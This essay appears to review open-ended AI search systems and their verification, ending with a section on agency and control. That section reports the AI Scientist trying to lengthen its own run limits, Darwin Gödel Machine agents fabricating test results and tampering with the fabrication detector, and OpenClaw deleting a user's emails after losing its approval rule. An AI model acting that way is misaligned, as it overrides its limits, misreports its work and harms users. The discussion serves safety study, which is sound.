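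| Version | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% |
| No archive, each new agent replaces the last | 23% |
| Archive, with the starting agent making every modification | 39% |
| Full system | 50% |

The archive seems to account for most of the improvement, since the version without it hardly progressed. But that version discards an agent even when its replacement is worse, so one bad modification can harm all later agents. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of returning to a better agent from the benefit of keeping weaker agents that may lead to better ones. A search that stored only its best agent would have only the first benefit.

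In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

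So 50% is an unreliable measure of how well the agent programs. Faulty tests would lower the figure and remembered solutions would raise it. The difference between the versions is more reliable, because all of them used the same kind of tasks and remembered solutions could have helped any of them. But it is still uncertain, because a search that selects agents by their scores can also select habits that suit a faulty test, and a longer search has more chances to do so. In a separate run on a different benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, so the method's gains don't depend entirely on one flawed set of tests.

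### Filtering out near-copies

If a language model keeps writing almost the same program, testing every version wastes time. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) filters out these near-copies before running them. It compares the text embedding of each new program with those of stored programs. If two are very similar, it uses a language model to check whether the difference matters, and if not, it has the new program rewritten.

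They tested the parts of this filter on packing 26 circles into a square, where a program can check that no circles overlap. Comparing embeddings improved the search, but asking the model added little. The model's mistakes are also fairly harmless here, because a wrong verdict can lose a useful program or waste a test but can't make overlapping circles count as a valid packing. The model judge in OMNI-EPIC did a similar job, but in that system a model also wrote the success test.

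Variety can also come from using several models. Georgiev and colleagues report that runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one, perhaps because a weaker model produces different approaches. On one fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls as the expensive one but was still the cheapest way to beat the published bound, at a cost of a few dollars. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions.

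### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They include claimed solutions to some of the best-known open problems in several fields. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Almost all came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). As far as OpenAI has described the process, it was not a search with an archive.

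It may have been more open-ended than that suggests. Some mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of certain very specific questions, and suspect the model posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

About 42% of the main results come with a formal proof in Lean, a proof assistant. Readers have to find any mistakes in the rest. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the error broke the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes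 722 papers on 372 math problems*, whereas Infobae credits outside experts.

Later results can inherit an error in this way whenever a search builds on its own output. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys 38 of the 372 families, based on an AI reading of each and a further review of selected statements and arguments. One family includes a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other OpenAI results, and at least one of those has no formal proof either.

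Specialists have reacted very differently to the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the ones that lack a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the writing as AI garbage. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the day of the release the start of a new era.

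Hard-to-read arguments have delayed confirmation even where a formal proof exists. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which, if true, would mean that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) is fairly sure that the proof is right because Lean has certified it. But he wrote a day after the release that humans apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for years, found much of the argument unclear.

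By contrast, Gangloff notes that mathematicians have already checked and understood an earlier OpenAI result, the 2026 disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. That was a single proof, and experts could give it their full attention.

Model reviewers can help with the unformalised proofs, but their approval is weak evidence. OSVerify, a system in which language models look for mistakes without a proof checker, found errors in all 11 OpenAI preprints that its developers gave it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal models had missed these errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that experts confirmed the errors and that the main conclusions survived revision.

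The *Notes* also describe an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture from 2022. OSVerify found a major error in the first draft. A model repaired it, three further model reviews found nothing wrong, and OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. A reported error is more useful than a report of no errors because it gives an expert a specific step to check.

### What a proof checker settles

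Lean checks each step of a proof written in its formal language. If every step is valid and the proof adds no assumptions of its own, the formal statement follows from Lean's basic rules. This holds regardless of how long the proof is, who wrote it or how many other attempts failed. A valid proof picked from 4,000 attempts is as sound as one found on the first try, whereas the best of 20 worthless prediction methods will look better than chance on a test.

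A formal statement can, however, differ from what its author meant. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2. Someone translating it into Lean might use natural numbers and forget to require that a, b and c be positive. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so a search could disprove the formal statement in one line. The checker would be right to accept that disproof, but it would not disprove Fermat's theorem.

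Such mistakes are common even among careful people. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that researchers translated by hand and reviewed. Language models then searched the statements for mistranslations and found them in 11. In seven other cases, the published theorem was false as printed because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections of mistranslations by October 2026. A search that tries thousands of such statements will tend to succeed first on those that a mistranslation has made too easy.

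People therefore still have to compare the formal statement with the original problem, which can be much less work than reading the proof. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the framework for three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and the Lean version has about a million lines. Five physicists checked that the formal statement matched the problem and said they were satisfied, but Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they do not claim to fully understand the written proof.

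The formal proof may also differ from the written one. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, the result stands, but Lean has not checked the argument that mathematicians read in the paper.

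A Lean proof can also establish less than the manuscript's title claims. One family in Xie's survey claims that a six-dimensional quantum system has exactly three "mutually unbiased bases", which are sets of measurements that reveal nothing about one another. The formal proof shows only that there are at most five, and the stronger claim relies on a numerical computation and hand-written error bounds. Xie counts 19 of the 38 families as having a formal proof of the main result, but did not run Lean on any of them and inspected two of the 19 only in part.

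### True results that may not be new

A proof checker doesn't test whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The Decoder explains in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* that the model had found existing solutions, which the person who runs a website of Erdős problems had missed. Those proofs could all have passed a checker even though they weren't new.

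The newer manuscripts raise subtler questions of credit. Xie found that the main technique in one manuscript, on the motion of charged particles, resembles earlier work that the manuscript never cites, although the summary of the model's reasoning cites it six times. Another manuscript solves a problem about operator algebras that a human preprint had solved two weeks earlier, but it acknowledges the preprint. Xie's judgments of novelty are provisional because they came from an AI's reading and an incomplete literature search.

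Formal correctness also doesn't show whether a result, or even a step in its proof, is worth having. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) compares OpenAI's Lean projects with human-written ones by measuring how many intermediate claims a proof could do without. OpenAI's projects had more of this redundancy than Mathlib in 95% of comparisons, and more than human research code in 85%. Unnecessary lemmas don't make a theorem false, but they take up readers' time, and a search that stores lemmas as stepping stones will fill its archive with them.

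### How much the archive adds, and how much the check

The experiments give much better evidence of what the archive contributes than of what the check contributes. The Darwin Gödel Machine barely improved without its archive. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) tried a version that kept returning to the same initial program instead of building on its successes, and it did clearly worse. POET failed to solve its hardest kinds of course when walkers couldn't move between courses.

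Most of these controls remove more than diversity. AlphaEvolve's control removes all accumulated progress, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's removes the chance to undo a mistake. Where researchers changed only diversity, the gains look smaller and less certain. ShinkaEvolve's filter helped, but more diversity did not improve the best of Ono Filho's packing programs.

None of these experiments ran the same search without the check, and it isn't obvious how one would, since AlphaEvolve needs a score to choose parents. One could replace the score with a model judge during the search, then test the final results properly to see how much worse they are. The loopholes in AlphaEvolve's evaluators give some indication, because even a slightly loose test led it to objects that weren't solutions.

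A rough comparison between OpenAI's release and Earle and colleagues' Picbreeder agents suggests that a check matters more than an archive for producing reliable results. OpenAI produced many formally proved theorems with a checker and apparently no archive. The Picbreeder agents had an archive but no check, and some of their archives filled partly with grey patterns. But the two projects used very different models and amounts of computation. A model that reasons for hours may also try many approaches and return to abandoned ones, which could serve some of the same purposes as an archive without storing anything between problems.

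Others can now use the released manuscripts as an archive. One manuscript, on the limits of simple logic circuits, includes a lemma about circuits three layers deep. Xie took this lemma and says that it extends to circuits of any fixed depth. The proof is to appear in a separate paper. The repository includes a Lean proof of the original result, but Xie has not compiled it.

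## Agency and control in a search without a fixed goal

Xie picked one lemma from OpenAI's manuscripts and extended it. In many open-ended systems, a program makes that kind of choice, acts on it, and uses the result to make the next one.

A language model asked what a robot might practise next only returns text. OMNI-EPIC uses such text to build a practice environment, trains a robot there and stores the outcome, which can then become part of a later prompt. The whole loop has agency, in a sense that requires no wishes or awareness, because the program around the model carries out the model's suggestions and can use the results to inform later ones.

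### Choosing a task and pursuing it

In discussing agents that set their own goals, Hughes and colleagues give Voyager, a program that plays the video game Minecraft, as an early example of a self-improving agent built on a language model. The language model proposes Voyager's tasks. The program prompts the model repeatedly to improve its attempt at each one, then stores verified skills in a library for later tasks. The model's weights don't have to change, so the abilities Voyager gains during a long run come from the material around the model, such as the skill library. A safety test of the model alone would not detect those abilities.

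While Voyager pursues a task, such as making an iron pickaxe, it has a definite goal and can succeed, fail or cheat like any other goal-directed program. When the task ends, Voyager chooses another, and only this choice is open-ended.

The lack of a fixed goal can be reassuring. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, retell a standard cautionary tale about a superintelligent machine that uses up the planet's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. The story depends on the goal never changing, whereas an open-ended search would presumably add a few paperclips to its archive and then look for something new.

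A program that picks its own goals can also be alarming, because nobody can state in advance what it will pursue. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) point out that a fixed reward at least helps people predict behaviour, because behaviour that earns a high reward is more likely than behaviour that earns a low one. Without a fixed reward, people lose that basis for prediction, and a bonus for novelty pushes behaviour away from anything they have already seen.

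A program that keeps changing tasks could still be dangerous. A single badly chosen task can do serious harm before the program moves on. Changing tasks also doesn't remove every constant aim. Extra time, money and computing power help with almost anything, so a program could keep acquiring them even as its stated goals changed.

Sheth and colleagues overstate the point when they call open-ended systems "intrinsically unpredictable". They derive this from the novelty half of the observer-based definition, which applies to an observer who has stopped learning. Under the other half, an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting the system's output. The definition therefore supports monitoring a system continuously rather than relying on one test before release. Unpredictable output may also be harmless, like the skull image from Picbreeder.

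They try to capture the weakness of a single test in a formula. The estimated risk of a future output A is

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

where h(A) is the harm A would do and M_t is what the observer has learned by time t. A safety certificate fails if this estimate is below an agreed limit for one output and above it for a later one. But both estimates use the observer's knowledge at the same time t, so this observer already expects the later output to be too risky. The more worrying case is an output that looks safe at time t and turns out not to be, which the formula leaves out.

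### What the designer controls

According to Ecoffet and colleagues, the designer of an open-ended search influences its products only indirectly. They separate three things that an ordinary optimiser keeps closer together:

- The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter hopes to get, including that nobody is harmed.
- The *explicit incentives* are what the algorithm actually rewards. In an open-ended search, these are often a guess about which pressures will lead to something good.
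- The *agent incentives* are whatever the resulting agents themselves pursue, if they can learn.

Their case study treats biological evolution as if its ideal objective were beneficial intelligence, though its explicit incentive was survival and reproduction. Humans evolved hunger and sexual desire, which served reproduction in the past but now also lead to obesity and sex with birth control.

Most AI safety researchers would consider such a gap a failure. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth in human life, including love and justice, exists because humans outgrew evolution's incentives. It may therefore be desirable for agents to outgrow their own incentives.

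This argument is interesting but a poor basis for a design. Evolution produced human intelligence only once, and humans are judging the result. Agents that stop following their incentives could develop any values, and Ecoffet and colleagues leave open whether such agents would come to share human values. They say the answer depends partly on whether there are moral truths that a rational agent could discover.

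They also compare two imaginary societies trying to develop a technology. In one, scientists study what they like and share everything, including better ways of making weapons. In the other, a central agency assigns the work and restricts what scientists tell each other. These controls would probably prevent most of the harm, but also much of the progress. Nobody knows how to design a system between the two that gets the most benefit for the least risk.

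Ecoffet and colleagues cite real cases with mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. Cane toads, released in Australia to control a pest, did great ecological damage without affecting the pest. One difference is that the fox breeders could choose again in every generation, whereas nobody could take back the toads. To measure how steerable a computer search is, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running it for a while, copying it, and continuing the copies with different random seeds to see how far they diverge. They offer few confident recommendations beyond such experiments.

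Hughes and colleagues see less conflict between safety and open-endedness. If people can no longer understand what a system produces, its output is no longer learnable for them, so by definition the system is no longer open-ended for them. Helping people follow the search is therefore part of making it useful. Guiding the search is harder because there may be no objective to adjust. They describe how to direct such a system effectively without ending its open-endedness as an open problem. They add that the danger grows when a system acts on its ideas immediately.

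Sheth and colleagues go further and claim that safety, speed and novelty form a trilemma, in which improving any two must make the third worse. They support this with examples but give no proof or measurement. The claim can hold only for a given quality of safety testing, because a test that took half as long would allow a faster search with no loss of safety or novelty.

### What developers have disclosed

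In 2024, Sakana AI reported that The AI Scientist had occasionally tried to get round the limits on its runs. When experiments took too long, for example, it tried to give itself more time instead of making them faster. Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* agrees that an AI scientist literally edited its code to remove its limitations, but argues that the incident deserves none of the excitement that description might cause. That seems fair, because editing experiment code was the system's job and it was trying to finish an experiment. Still, the incident shows that a system can try to get round its limits without having a grand final goal. The AI Scientist was pursuing one small task, and extra time is useful for almost any task.

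The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own code, is a more serious example. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the agent sometimes made up the results of tests it had never run, and later relied on them as if they were real. The developers then asked it to fix this problem and scored its attempts. Many versions made real improvements, but some instead interfered with the method for detecting made-up results, against explicit instructions, and one of these got a perfect score.

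The developers caught this because the archive, which supplies stepping stones for the search, also records every change and its ancestry. But the cases they found can't show how many others went unnoticed. Sakana AI says this case was easy to detect and that preventing such cheating needs more work.

### Bounded domains

The simplest restraint is a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what a program can affect. Sakana AI recommended one for The AI Scientist and used one for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

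A sandbox may restrict open-ended search only slightly in mathematics or programming, where a program can test its ideas inside it, but in biology it rules out the experiments that could show a hypothesis to be false. One might accept that restriction because, as Sakana AI also explains, a system told to find interesting new biological materials and given access to a robotic laboratory could make something dangerous before anyone realised.

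Restricting what the search itself can produce has greater drawbacks. Hughes and colleagues note that the rules of Go made AlphaGo's search manageable but also confined it to Go. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping a search close to behaviour that people already know to be safe. Suppose each new behaviour may differ from a known safe one by at most 1 unit. If only the original behaviours count as safe, the search can never get more than 1 unit away from them, so it soon stops being open-ended. If each approved behaviour joins the safe set, 100 steps can take the search 100 units away, but its safety then depends on all 100 approvals being right.

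Developers routinely use sandboxes, but a run without an escape is weak evidence about a more capable system. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a direct test of restrictions on the search itself, based on MAP-Elites. The program would get a list of wanted cells and a list of forbidden ones, and would have to find excellent solutions for the wanted cells without ever discovering a good one for a forbidden cell. They did not run the test. Its results would be useful because a forbidden cell may contain the stepping stone to a wanted one.

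### Human selection

People can also choose which candidates the search builds on, as Picbreeder's visitors did. Combining human choice with novelty search made the search faster in Woolley and Stanley's mazes, and Ecoffet and colleagues suggest testing whether it can also make the results safer. The AI Scientist's developers filtered its workshop papers for quality, which shows that human selection is practical on a small scale but is little evidence of whether it would catch something dangerous.

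Having a person review every candidate is slow in a large search. Sheth and colleagues report that FunSearch needed about a million iterations to find a useful rule for packing bins. At one minute each, checking them all would take a person over eight years of full-time work. Checking only the candidates about to become parents would be quicker, but the reviewer would have to recognise a danger several steps before it appeared. Replacing the reviewer with a model trained on human preferences would save more time, but it would bring back the problem of searches that exploit errors in the model judging them.

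A search may lose less of its open-endedness if people remove only the dangerous candidates and leave the dull ones, since dull candidates are often the ones it needs later. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) recommends a closer partnership, in which AI systems and human researchers work together from the first idea to the experiment. It claims this would be faster and safer than leaving AI to improve itself.

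### Approval before acting

People can also let a system search freely but require permission before anyone acts on its results. The workshop trial of The AI Scientist worked this way. Lu and colleagues obtained approval from a university ethics board and withdrew the papers to avoid setting a precedent for publishing automated research before scientists had agreed on standards for it.

Holding back the papers did not slow the search, because it had already finished. A delay does more harm when the next step depends on the result. If an experiment takes a day and approval takes a week, a laboratory that could have run 365 experiments in a row in a year will run about 45. An archive reduces the harm, since the program can work on other branches while it waits.

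The approval rule also has to be kept where the agent can't lose or change it. Sheth and colleagues describe a reported incident in which OpenClaw, an autonomous agent with access to a user's email, had been told to ask before acting. During a long task, it lost that instruction from its working memory and began deleting emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. OpenClaw wasn't running an open-ended search, but any agent that works for long periods could fail in the same way. A mail server that required the user's confirmation for every deletion would have enforced the rule even after the agent lost the instruction.

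### What a self-modifying agent may change

Some experimental evidence bears on how much performance is lost by controlling agents that rewrite themselves. *Hyperagents* (2026), by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents can also rewrite the procedure that produces new agents. The agents had to predict whether conferences would accept papers and write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median test scores over five runs.

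| Version | Predicting decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Procedure for making new agents held fixed | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The agent improved much less when the procedure was held fixed. However, the scores of 0 exaggerate the difference, because the starting agent scored 0 for answering in the wrong format, and part of the improvement came from learning the right one.

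In all these versions, people controlled how the program scored agents and chose parents. A further experiment let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. Their average score over both tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice throughout and 0.532 for the rule that people had written. These differences were not statistically significant, so keeping the rule under human control did not measurably lower scores, at least in a small test with a good hand-written rule.

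Neither experiment measured whether the restraint made the agents safer. Progress also levelled off within a few hundred iterations, perhaps because the tasks and the scoring stayed fixed. The researchers suggest letting both evolve, which would loosen the restraints they kept for stability and safety.

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that human control can weaken gradually as a model shapes or authorises more of its own updates. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) adds that a system that can modify itself can also modify its guardrails. According to the same survey, if a developer promised to keep self-improvement below some threshold, the technical literature doesn't yet offer a way to demonstrate that a training loop had stayed below it.
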